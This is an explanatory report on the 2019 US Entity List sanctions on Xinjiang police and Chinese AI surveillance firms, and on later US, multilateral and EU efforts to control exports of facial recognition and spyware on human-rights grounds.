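# Xinjiang sanctions as precedent for human-rights-based export controls on AI and surveillance technology

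## The October 2019 listing of the Xinjiang police and eight technology companies

In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to the police of Xinjiang, a region in north-western China, and to eight Chinese technology companies, citing the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities there. Several of the companies were leading developers of artificial intelligence. Governments had mostly used export controls to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from adversaries. The decision's strength as a precedent for using export controls to protect human rights depends on what it changed in law, in later policy and for the companies.

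The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on civilian goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) specify which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the United States, move between foreign countries, or reach certain users.

Some of these controls are item-based, meaning they depend on what the product is. BIS describes these products in its Commerce Control List. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on that list are classed as EAR99, which covers most ordinary commercial goods and usually requires no licence. End-user controls depend on who receives the item, whatever it is. The best known is the Entity List, a published list of foreign organisations. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS often presumes it will refuse.

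Early listings concerned weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department listed the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission in November 1998, after Pakistan tested a nuclear device (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2011). A rule in the Federal Register (2008) added a broader ground, conduct contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, but military end use (use by or for a foreign army or its weapons) remained a standard reason. In a typical case from June 2019, BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon, which had publicly acknowledged military users of its machines, together with three chip and computing firms tied to Sugon and a computing institute under the Chinese army's General Staff (BIS, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry*, 2019).

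The Xinjiang listings did not require evidence of a link to the army. The Washington research institute CSIS reported in *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities* that the Chinese government had since 2017 detained over one million Uyghurs and members of other minorities in camps outside the court system. Police watched the rest of the population with face recognition cameras and apps that monitored their phones, and used software to search the resulting data for "high risk" people to detain.

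### The rule of 9 October 2019

The Commerce Department announced the listing on 7 October, and it took effect two days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 entities: the Public Security Bureau of the Xinjiang region, 18 municipal, prefectural and other police bureaus under it, the Xinjiang Police College, and eight companies. BIS published no separate reasons for listing any of the eight companies. CSIS compiled press reports about them.

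| Company | Business | Alleged role, as CSIS summarised press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Video surveillance | Built, with Dahua, a face recognition system meant to identify ethnic minorities; began to phase it out in 2018 |
| Dahua | Video surveillance | As for Hikvision |
| iFlytek | Speech recognition | Supplied voiceprint technology to police bureaus in Xinjiang |
| Megvii | Face recognition | Worked with the government on software for mass surveillance |
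| Yitu | AI, including face recognition | As for Megvii |
| SenseTime | AI, including face recognition | Supplied software for the national surveillance system, including smart glasses for police |
| Meiya Pico | Digital forensics | Had links to an app with which police copied data from phones during street checks |
| Yixin | Micro- and nanofabrication equipment | Analysed data to help the authorities watch minorities |

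Some of these allegations are tied more closely to Xinjiang than others. The one against iFlytek involves specific police bureaus in the region, while the one against SenseTime concerns a national system, and police also used the phone app in other regions. In October BIS covered all 28 organisations in a single sentence, whereas in the Sugon rule it had explained, company by company, who owned what and who used the machines.

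The End-User Review Committee made the decision. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. To list an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A majority can add a name, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, exempts the rules that make these changes from the usual public notice and comment.

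Once the rule took effect, anyone supplying a listed organisation needed a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and none of the usual licence exceptions applied. The law firm Covington explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019) that these items include everything located in or exported from the United States and everything made there, wherever it now is. They also include foreign-made goods if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of their value, with lower thresholds for a few sensitive kinds of content. The foreign direct product rule adds certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. EAR99 goods are also covered, so an American-made office computer needed a licence if the buyer was the Urumqi police.

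BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial, which means refusal unless there is a strong reason to grant. It would decide case by case on applications for items under eight Commerce Control List entries, which cover goods such as explosives detectors and protective equipment, and for some consumer and medical goods that protect against chemical or biological agents. The Sugon entries had no such exception. The most likely explanation is that the committee did not want to withhold safety equipment from a police force, even one it was listing for repression.

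The rule is broad, but it controls only what a listed organisation can obtain. Under it, Hikvision could still sell cameras to American shops, keep its bank accounts and freely buy any component not subject to the EAR.

### A new ground for listing companies

The legal basis was section 744.11(b) of the EAR, the broad ground dating from 2008. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting contrary to the national security*, the text of that section, five examples follow the general standard:

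1. supporting people engaged in terrorism;
2. strengthening the military, or the capacity to support terrorism, of governments that the United States has designated as sponsors of terrorism;
3. dealing in conventional weapons against US interests;
4. obstructing an official check on how a buyer is using an American item;
5. conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR.

None of the five examples concerns how a government treats its own people. But BIS describes them as "illustrative", and in October 2019 the committee relied only on the general wording. It cited only foreign policy interests for the Xinjiang organisations, whereas for Sugon it had found activities contrary to both national security and foreign policy interests. It determined that the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to foreign policy interests and that the eight companies were "enabling" those activities.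 All 28 had been implicated in abuses in a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance".

"Enabling" was the most important word in that finding because it made a supplier answerable for what its customer did. The government did not have to prove that the company had broken American export law or that an American part had ended up in a police camera.

The EAR already addressed human rights before the listing. BIS had long required licences for police and detection equipment for what it calls crime control reasons, and it describes those requirements as supporting the protection of human rights (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). But they apply to specific items, such as restraints or fingerprinting equipment, and not to the general-purpose chips and servers on which a modern surveillance system runs. Applying the human rights ground to the user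 allowed BIS to restrict exports of those chips and servers to the listed entities.

CSIS called the listing the first time the government had explicitly treated human rights as a foreign policy interest that justified a place on the Entity List. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) wrote more narrowly that it appeared to be the first use of the list against companies accused of human rights violations that did not otherwise involve items subject to the EAR. Two earlier cases are similar enough to test both claims.

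In December 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Infotec, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Waseem Jawad, who traded under its name. Jawad had bought American internet filters that then went to Syria. In announcing the listing, BIS head Eric Hirschhorn spoke of keeping technology that could further "the repression of the Syrian people" from their government. The legal text in the Federal Register (2011) does not mention repression. It describes a classic diversion case, in which the order named an Iraqi ministry as the end user but the filters were shipped to the Emirates and then to Damascus.

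The second case is legally closer to the Xinjiang listing, though its subject is less similar. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2018) added 15 South Sudanese organisations, including private companies, solely for activities contrary to foreign policy interests. BIS did not mention human rights. According to The EastAfrican's *US sanctions South Sudan oil companies to choke off war funds* (2018), the State Department said it was targeting oil revenue to press President Salva Kiir to end the country's civil war.

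Both claims that the 2019 decision was a first hold up, but each part of it had a precedent. BIS had already listed a trader in surveillance equipment because of repression, and it had already listed private firms on foreign policy grounds alone. In October 2019 the committee combined the two and stated in the rule that the abuse itself was the reason for the listings.

The reasoning later held up in court. Changji Esquel, a textile company that BIS listed in July 2020 over alleged forced labour, sued to have its listing suspended. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it in 2022. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *Export Restrictions May Be Imposed for Human Rights Violations* that BIS read the judgment as affirming its authority to list entities on human rights grounds, and cited the judgment when it added human rights to section 744.11 in 2023.

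### Objections and further listings

China's Foreign Ministry denied that such human rights problems existed in Xinjiang, called the listing interference in the country's internal affairs and demanded its withdrawal. Hikvision said it strongly opposed the decision and noted that it had hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, in January 2019 to advise it on human rights. Megvii objected that projects in Xinjiang had brought in about 1 percent of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. The company was disputing the extent of its involvement, which leaves open whether a small contract can enable serious abuse. The committee's standard sets no minimum level of involvement.

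The State Department imposed visa restrictions on Chinese officials at the same time. In July 2020 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on the regional Public Security Bureau and four current or former officials, freezing any assets they had in the United States and barring Americans from dealing with them. It acted under a different law, the Global Magnitsky Act, which Congress had written specifically to address human rights abuse and corruption. These sanctions did not target any of the eight companies.

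The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made four more rounds of Xinjiang listings after October 2019. It listed nine organisations in June 2020, including the face recognition company CloudWalk, and eleven in July 2020, mostly over forced labour and the collection of genetic data. It added five in June 2021, mostly makers of materials for solar panels, and 14 in July 2021. By BIS's count, it had listed 103 organisations for human rights reasons by July 2024. The five Xinjiang rounds, including the first, account for 67 of them, or about two-thirds, so BIS had also begun to list organisations on human rights grounds in other cases.

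Companies can also get off the list. BIS listed the network equipment company Sandvine in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for mass web monitoring and censorship. It removed Sandvine that October, after reforms to prevent the misuse of the company's technology against democracy and human rights, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 26 Entities*.

BIS made 143 additions to the Entity List in 2025, the last of them in October, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports none between then and 26 June 2026, after an average of one round every 35 days from 2018 to 2024. Because additions stopped on every ground, the pause is weak evidence of a loss of interest in human rights in particular.

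### What happened to the companies

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the listing would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", as reported in Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. CSIS expected that losing American processing chips would impair some of the companies, at least in the short term.

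Hikvision, iFlytek and SenseTime all reported higher revenue in 2024 than around the time of the listing. Hikvision's revenue was about 49.8 billion yuan in 2018, the last full year before the listing, 81.4 billion in 2021 and 92.5 billion in 2024. iFlytek's revenue almost tripled between 2018 and 2024, from 7.9 billion to 23.3 billion yuan, but its net profit changed little, at a little over half a billion yuan in both years. SenseTime's revenue was less steady. It rose from about 3.0 billion yuan in 2019 to 4.7 billion in 2021, fell to 3.4 billion in 2023 and recovered to 3.8 billion in 2024, then grew by roughly a third in the first half of 2025.

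The Entity List explains only part of this. Congress had barred US federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua equipment before October 2019, and in November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of the two companies' equipment for sale. SenseTime had to postpone its Hong Kong share offering in December 2021 because the Treasury had just forbidden Americans to invest in the company, but the offering went ahead within weeks and raised about $740 million. BIS also placed tighter limits on several of the eight in October 2022. All three companies earn most of their money in China, where a US listing does not reduce demand.

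The listing more clearly harmed the companies' supply and partnerships. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its research collaboration with iFlytek in early 2020. iFlytek now trains its language models on Huawei processors, though the later chip controls would probably have forced that switch anyway. The listing was meant to reduce the capability of the Xinjiang police. These figures cannot establish whether it did, and growing sales at the police's suppliers give little reason to think so.

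### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

A gap in the Entity List may partly explain this. A listing applies to the named organisation and does not automatically extend to its unlisted subsidiaries, as Covington told its clients the day after the rule took effect. Exporters had to be wary of front companies, but a genuine, legally separate subsidiary could keep buying. SenseTime relied on this reading in the prospectus for its share offering, which treated the restrictions as applying only to one group company, Beijing SenseTime.

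BIS moved to close the gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own at least 50 percent, directly or through other firms (Federal Register, 2025). The law firm Linklaters, in *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions* (2025), called this a marked departure from long-standing practice and noted that exporters would now have to establish who owns their customers or obtain a licence.

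The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after which it was due to return automatically. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), published on the day the first suspension ran out, extended the pause to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason, but the timing points to trade diplomacy. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Beijing extended the suspension of its own trade measures for two months the same day, after a call between senior officials of the two countries. As of early December 2026, a separate and unlisted subsidiary of Hikvision or SenseTime therefore remains outside the 2019 restrictions. Whether that changes in January depends at least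 partly on negotiations over tariffs and port fees.

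## The attempt to control facial recognition exports, from 2020 onward

The 2019 listing did not stop unlisted police forces in other Chinese provinces or other countries from ordering the same kind of surveillance system. Nine months after the listing, BIS began to consider controlling the technology itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Surveillance Systems and Other Items of Human Rights Concern* (2020), published on 17 July, was a notice of inquiry, which seeks public comment before any rule is drafted. BIS issued it as part of a periodic review of the items it controls for crime control reasons, the first full one since 2008, so the notice covered police helmets, lie detectors, fingerprint powder and lasers that dazzle people as well as facial recognition, which was at the top of the list.

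The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already controlled exports of equipment that identifies people by fingerprint or voice. Police fingerprint systems fall under entry 3A981 of the Commerce Control List. *Fingerprint Analysis Equipment*, a BIS guidance page, describes the entry's target as automated systems that can compare a set of prints with a database of potentially millions in seconds. Crowd-scanning systems do the same with faces, at a distance and often without the person's knowledge, but the entry did not cover them.

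### The questions of July 2020

BIS wanted criteria, including performance figures, that would separate products for consumers and businesses from products for police, security services or mass surveillance. Such criteria are hard to write because the underlying software may be much the same across all the uses BIS itself described. People unlock phones with facial recognition, and factories use it to admit staff. Casinos scan crowds with it to find barred customers, airports to find criminals, and police to find missing children or individual protesters.

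The high-resolution cameras that supply these systems with images were then classified as EAR99. BIS also asked whether a threshold for resolution or frame rate could identify the cameras best suited to police and intelligence work, and what such a threshold would cost American manufacturers.

Under the most ambitious option, BIS would have controlled biometric systems as a group instead of treating each technology separately. These systems recognise people by physical traits such as the iris, veins, earlobe, gait or heartbeat. The control would cover only those that identify people without their cooperation or even their awareness. It would exempt systems that check whether someone may enter a building or use a device, and could also exempt EAR99 parts. Such a rule would not go out of date each time an engineer found a new trait to measure. It would also depend on whether the person takes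 part knowingly, which is much closer to the human rights concern than a camera's resolution is.

In the notice, BIS cited only China as an example of abuse. It wrote that China had deployed facial recognition in Xinjiang amid "repression, mass arbitrary detention and high technology surveillance", almost the same words it had used in the 2019 listing. It added that reporters had found cameras about every hundred metres in several cities, and face recognition checkpoints at petrol stations, shopping centres and mosque entrances. The repeated wording is good evidence that BIS's reasons for the listing also influenced its thinking about item-based controls, though BIS might have held the review even without the listing.

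### The licensing rule of October 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy on 6 October 2020, three weeks after comments closed, but did not resolve the questions it had asked about facial recognition. *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) rewrote section 742.7(b) of the EAR, which governs how officials decide on license applications for police and detection equipment.

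Under the old text, BIS generally favoured an application unless there was civil disorder in the country or evidence that the importing government might have violated internationally recognised human rights. The new text keeps the exception for civil disorder but replaces the second exception with a risk that the buyer will use the items to violate or abuse human rights. Officials now have to judge how the buyer will use the product rather than the government's record. The new test also covers abuse by private companies and other non-government buyers. In principle it could help some exporters, since a government's bad record no longer counts by itself against the sale of a product that is unlikely to play any part in abuse.

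The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the test beyond crime control items to anything that needs a licence for any reason other than short supply, if the buyer could use the item specifically to violate or abuse human rights. BIS had in mind certain telecommunications, information security and sensor products. An official reviewing an application to export a sensor controlled on national security grounds can therefore consider whether a secret police force will use it to follow dissidents. The BIS text in force in April 2026 has the same wording.

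The rule leaves a large gap because it widens the grounds for refusing a licence without requiring licences for more exports. If an item is EAR99 and the buyer is not on the Entity List, the exporter usually does not need a licence, so officials have no application to refuse. In 2020 this applied to the high-resolution cameras BIS had asked about in July.

BIS did create new requirements for one product the same day, water cannon for riot and crowd control. A separate rule added them to the Commerce Control List, with a licence needed for most countries outside NATO and a few other allies. In November 2019, Congress had ordered a ban on licences to export water cannon to the Hong Kong police, and until then exports of them to Hong Kong had generally not needed a licence. BIS could therefore still write an item-based control for human rights reasons, and do so quickly. But facial recognition,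 unlike riot-control water cannon, has many ordinary uses, such as unlocking phones and boarding planes.

### Controlling the item or the buyer

The notice drew 22 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported in 2024 that 11 of them favoured end-use and end-user controls over adding items to the list. Exporters argued that the relevant products are widespread and have many uses, so it would be hard to write a list entry narrow enough to exclude the harmless ones. They also argued that a broad entry could hold back innovation and American technological leadership, and that even a well-drafted one might soon be obsolete. Some commenters pointed to the car industry's work on facial recognition for keyless entry and ignition, and others to the technology's value in airports and criminal investigations.

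Universities had a separate reason for concern because the EAR treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A new entry could therefore have required American laboratories to get licences before sharing unpublished work with foreign nationals.

IBM, by contrast, urged the Commerce Department in September 2020 to restrict exports of facial recognition systems that match one face against many. It wanted the controls to cover both the high-resolution cameras and the matching software. IBM had announced in June that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, so it had less to lose from such controls than its competitors did. The democracy group Freedom House also argued for tighter controls. Other commenters described governments that track people's movements and link them to profiles containing fingerprints, iris scans, blood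 types and DNA analysis.

The exporters were right that the technology is widespread, as BIS's own list of uses shows. But when the alternative they prefer is a list of named buyers, BIS has to keep finding new ones to add. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, uses government and corporate records to map surveillance supply chains in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and concludes that the procurement networks are built to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls. If that is right, BIS will always add names late. An item-based control applies even to buyers BIS has never heard of, and the exporter at least knows what it is selling.

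A more basic problem with both approaches is that no international export control regime has adopted the American crime control requirements, so a customer refused in the United States can look elsewhere. Chinese police have little need for foreign suppliers because they can buy from Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii at home. An American control on finished facial recognition systems would probably matter more in countries without their own industry.

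### The draft rule of July 2024

BIS proposed both kinds of control on 29 July 2024. Congress had provided part of the authority for them in December 2022 by allowing BIS to regulate what Americans do for foreign security services as well as for military intelligence.

The draft would have created a new category of buyer, the "foreign-security end user". The category included governmental and other bodies with "the authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force" in their official duties, from national ministries to municipal police bureaus. It also included anyone performing such functions for them, and BIS gave private contractors, genomic data centres, prisons, labour camps and re-education facilities as examples. Investigators had reported several of these kinds of institution in Xinjiang. The definition excluded ambulance, fire and rescue services.

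An exporter would need a licence to knowingly sell such a buyer anything on the Commerce Control List if the United States had placed the buyer's country under an arms embargo, as it has China, or under a full embargo, or had designated it a sponsor of terrorism. BIS would decide case by case, with a presumption of denial where it saw an unacceptable risk of human rights abuse. It intended to keep approving goods needed for public health or safety, including at airports and railway stations.

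The draft covered far more buyers than the 2019 listing, but fewer goods. Sales to an unlisted force would need a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, unless BIS notified the seller that a particular sale required one. The new buyer category also would not have covered police in some countries. Egypt, for example, whose web censorship led BIS to list Sandvine in 2024, is in neither of the draft's country groups.

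The limits on Americans' own activities were narrower still. BIS proposed to require US persons, including American companies, to get a licence before providing "support", which can include assistance involving no American goods. The requirement would apply only to support for security bodies marked with a new footnote 8 on the Entity List, and BIS left those designations to a later rule. A companion draft published the same day, Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), set out parallel controls for military and intelligence users and a revised definition of "support".

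BIS proposed to control items by adding facial recognition systems and their specially designed components to entry 3A981, and software specially designed to analyse and match facial features to entry 3D980. The related technology (the know-how for making the systems) would fall under 3E980 without a change to its text. All three entries require a licence for exports to most countries outside NATO and some other allies, so this part of the draft would have covered Egypt.

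BIS explained that it was targeting systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but the proposed entry, 3A981, covers "facial recognition systems" without that limit. A note excludes products that detect or authenticate a person rather than identify one, and products that give individuals access to their own devices or to buildings. Read literally, the entry would include a shop's system for recognising known thieves. A final rule would have needed to settle whether BIS meant the narrower or the broader scope.

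BIS had also dropped the distinction in its 2020 notice between systems that need a person's active permission and systems that work covertly. It now saw no effective difference between them, because cameras had become so small and easy to hide. The draft instead distinguishes systems by task, exempting those that check whether a person is who they claim to be and requiring a licence for those that find out who a stranger is. A product's task is easier to test than consent, although a supplier could presumably adapt the same matching software to either task.

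BIS expected the whole package to produce fewer than 200 licence applications, a small number for a rule with such wide definitions. It presumably thought either that few American companies sold to these buyers or that many would stop trying to.

### A sale to a city police bureau

Suppose an American company offers a crowd-scanning system to a city police bureau in China that is not on the Entity List. Under current law, 3A981 does not cover the system because it matches faces, not fingerprints. If none of its parts needs a licence for China under another entry, the company can ship it without applying to BIS. BIS then has no application to review, so the October 2020 test does not apply, however likely abuse may be.

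The main complication is the EAR's control on military end users. A Bureau of Industry and Security presentation shows that the control covers some cameras and information security products, and the definition of a military end user includes national police. An exporter would have to establish whether a city bureau meets that definition, and the example assumes that it does not.

Under the 2024 draft, the company would need a licence both because the system would fall under 3A981, which requires one for China, and because the bureau would be a foreign-security end user in a country under an arms embargo. Approval would be very unlikely. Besides BIS's own policy, a law Congress passed after the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown suspends licences for crime control equipment to China unless the president waives the ban. Placing facial recognition in 3A981 would probably have brought it under that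 law and so barred sales of American crowd-scanning systems to any buyer in China.

The bureau could still have bought general-purpose EAR99 cameras from the United States, unless BIS had told the seller otherwise, and connected them to Chinese software. An American engineer could have helped install that software, because the limits on support would not have applied to a bureau without the footnote 8 marking.

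A phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face needs no licence under 3A981 today, and the draft's exemption for personal devices would have kept it out of that entry. A Chinese bank could still have bought it for its staff. The police bureau might have needed a licence, because many phones are on the Commerce Control List for their encryption, and the draft required a licence for any listed item going to such a buyer. BIS would then have judged the risk of abuse case by case.

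### What became of the draft

The draft drew 17 comments, and the comment period closed on 27 September 2024. As of early December 2026, BIS appears to have neither adopted the draft nor formally withdrawn it.

The draft facial recognition rule dropped out of BIS's published plans early in the second Trump administration. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, which summarises the spring 2025 agenda, lists the companion rule on military and intelligence users at the final stage but omits the facial recognition rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's 2026 summary of a later agenda still includes the companion rule, now as a proposed rule due within a year, but the facial recognition rule is missing from the short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn lists.

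In eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text as of 12 August 2026, neither 3A981 nor 3D980 mentions facial recognition. CustomsMobile's *Control Policy*, a July 2026 copy of the end-user rules, ends at section 744.23 and so lacks the section 744.25 that the draft would have added. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amended both parts of the EAR again in November 2026, but it concerns advanced chips.

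A general slowdown explains some of this. Miller & Chevalier described BIS as relatively inactive for most of the administration's first year and a half, amid high staff turnover and a long government shutdown, and noted that it had retreated from some proposed restrictions. But BIS kept the military and intelligence draft on its agenda during that time. Since the two drafts came out on the same day and share much of their design, the most likely reason BIS treated them differently is that it gave the human rights rule a lower priority.

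One surveillance control remains on the agenda, covering equipment that monitors telecommunications networks. BIS justified it on national security and foreign policy grounds and said it came out of discussions with international partners. BIS hoped to issue the rule in July 2025, but by 2026 had moved it to the list of actions not expected within twelve months. The facial recognition draft could in theory move faster, since BIS could issue a final version without another round of public comment.

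## The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative and its code of conduct

Buyers that the United States turns away have many other suppliers of surveillance technology. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counted 188 companies in 31 countries that make tools for covertly monitoring communications. These tools include phone interception equipment and spyware, which secretly monitors or takes over a phone or computer. Only 35 of the companies were in the United States. The count excludes facial recognition and probably misses firms in China and Russia, where fewer sources exist.

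Suppliers can also move. After governments began to control exports of intrusion software, the spyware maker FinFisher reportedly shifted that work to countries outside the main export control agreement. Other companies stayed and tried to comply. One European maker of network surveillance systems saw the controls as an advantage because they could bring it more political and economic support from its government.

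### The limits of the Wassenaar Arrangement

The main multilateral agreement on dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, through which 42 countries keep common lists of items that need an export licence. Dual-use items are supposed to be listed because they matter to military capabilities. Since 2012, members have stretched that test by adding five kinds of surveillance tool, including some spyware and phone interception equipment, which makers design for police and intelligence agencies.

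Wassenaar members require a licence to export a listed item, but each government decides whether to grant it. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) points out that Wassenaar recommends weighing the risk of human rights violations when a state exports conventional weapons, but has no equivalent recommendation for dual-use items. A member can therefore follow every Wassenaar rule and still license the export of spyware to a government that uses it against journalists.

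Members must also approve every change to the lists by consensus. Russia is a member, and agreement on emerging technologies has reportedly become harder since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A new Wassenaar control on police technology would need Russia's consent and would not bind China, which is not a member and is home to Hikvision and SenseTime.

### The launch in December 2021

On 10 December 2021 the United States launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative with Australia, Denmark and Norway at the Summit for Democracy, a meeting of governments hosted by the Biden administration. According to the White House, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom supported it.

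In *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia*, Biden, Morrison and colleagues (2021) promised to work over the next year towards a "voluntary, nonbinding written code of conduct". States that joined would pledge to use export controls against the spread of technology that enables serious human rights abuses. The leaders also promised to consult industry and academia. They blamed "authoritarian governments" but named no country, company or product, and did not promise to refuse any export.

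In a fact sheet about the launch, the White House presented the Initiative as building on steps the United States had already taken, and it named the July 2021 round of Xinjiang listings first. The administration evidently saw those listings as part of a policy it now wanted other governments to share.

The US Treasury banned American investment in SenseTime on the day the initiative launched, and the ban, unlike the joint statement, was binding.

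### The code of 30 March 2023

The code appeared at the second Summit for Democracy. Sources give the number of subscribing states as 24 or 25. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023) lists the United States and 23 other governments. Export Compliance Daily's *US Issues New Export Control Code of Conduct, Export Guidance* (2023), published a day later, adds Costa Rica, so the correct figure is 25. Costa Rica either joined at the last moment or was left off the first list by mistake.

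The full text is in DFAT's *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, on the website of Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. The subscribing states make six main commitments:

1. They will "make efforts to ensure" that their laws, policies and enforcement can control dual-use exports to users who could misuse them for serious human rights abuses. This is the central promise, and a state can keep it without refusing a single licence.
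2. They will consult companies, researchers and civil society, including members of vulnerable groups.
3. They will share information with each other about the threats and risks of such technologies.
4. They will develop and apply best practices for controlling exports to buyers who pose an unacceptable risk of abuse. They will also seek assurances from recipients against misuse and re-export, and require enough information to assess the risk. These are the most practical steps in the code, since a licensing officer could apply them to an individual sale.
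5. They will encourage companies to check their own sales for human rights risks, in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.
6. They will aim to help other states do the same, and encourage them to join.

The states also agreed to meet annually or at other intervals they choose. They would use the meetings to set up a voluntary exchange of information, name contact points and discuss human rights concerns about licence applications. They would also look for ways to work with the existing export control regimes.

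The code refers to "surveillance tools and other technologies", which is broad enough to include facial recognition. But it has no list of goods or buyers, and it does not require states to report licence refusals or respect each other's refusals. If the United States refuses to license a sale to a foreign police force, a company in another subscribing state can still make the sale. Wassenaar members at least tell each other when they deny a dual-use licence for a country outside the group.

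The Bureau of Industry and Security summarised the code more strongly than its text supports. According to the bureau, states are to "take human rights into account when reviewing potential exports". None of the six commitments contains that instruction, although the preamble refers to applying export controls so that buyers use goods in line with human rights law.

India, Israel and Italy have not subscribed to the code, although by Bromley and Maletta's count they are home to 58 percent of the companies that make spyware. Exporters in all three countries still face licensing, because Italy and India belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement and Israel applies Wassenaar's dual-use list, but the three governments have not made the code's additional human rights pledge.

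### American listings before and after the code

BIS amended section 744.11 of the EAR in March 2023, when the code was published. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023), the amendment expressly makes "protecting human rights worldwide" a basis for adding an organisation to the Entity List. Since October 2019, BIS had based such listings on the section's general reference to foreign policy interests. Mondaq's *The Department of Commerce Enhances Focus on Human Rights* describes a related change, under which BIS can also cite human rights when it notifies exporters that specific items require a licence.

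The amendment mainly confirmed a power that BIS had been using for over three years and that a federal appeals court had supported in 2022. It still matters for the precedent because a later administration could stop using human rights as a ground for listing, but would have to issue a new rule to remove it from the regulations.

BIS added 11 organisations to the Entity List at the same time, with a presumption of denial for licences. Mayer Brown's *US and International Partners Publish Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023) breaks them down by country:

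| Country | Organisations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | Alleged part in the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang |
| Myanmar | 3 | Support for the Myanmar military, accused of attacking civilians |
| Russia | 2 | Support for the Myanmar military |
| Nicaragua | 1, the police | Alleged serious human rights abuses |

The listing of the Nicaraguan police is the closest parallel to the 2019 listing, because BIS again restricted a police force for how it treated people in its own country. The Myanmar cases are less clear evidence of a new approach, since support for a foreign army was already a familiar reason for a listing.

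BIS also published guidance for exporters that day. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS expects exporters to look for human rights concerns before they apply for a licence, and that they may not "self-blind" by ignoring information that reaches them in the normal course of business.

BIS's best-known listing of a surveillance supplier outside China, that of the Israeli company NSO Group, came before the code. BIS listed NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, in November 2021, along with another Israeli company, Candiru. The White House said both had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and academics, as well as government officials and embassy workers. Bromley and Maletta give malicious cyber activities as the reason for the listing. Because it involved both security and human rights, the NSO Group listing is a weaker precedent for controls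 based purely on human rights than the listing of the Xinjiang police.

NSO Group tried to get off the list, but the US government reportedly decided in May 2025 to keep it there. Sandvine, listed over censorship in Egypt, got off after eight months by changing its business. One likely reason for the difference is that network equipment has many ordinary customers, so its maker can give up repressive customers and still have a business, while spyware is sold mainly to governments. Hikvision would probably lose far more by leaving the Chinese state's projects than it does from an American listing.

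### The European Union's binding rule

Twelve of the 25 subscribing states belong to the European Union, which had adopted a binding rule before the Initiative began. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation applies directly in every member state, although national authorities issue the licences. Article 5 covers "cyber-surveillance items" that are not on the EU's control list. Exporters need a licence for any that may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or of the laws of war.

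There are two main ways to trigger the requirement. A national authority can tell an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. Otherwise, the exporter must notify the authority if its own checks have made it aware that the buyer may intend such a use. The second depends heavily on how well companies investigate their customers, since a careless exporter may never find anything to report. The European Commission published guidelines in October 2024 that describe warning signs of misuse.

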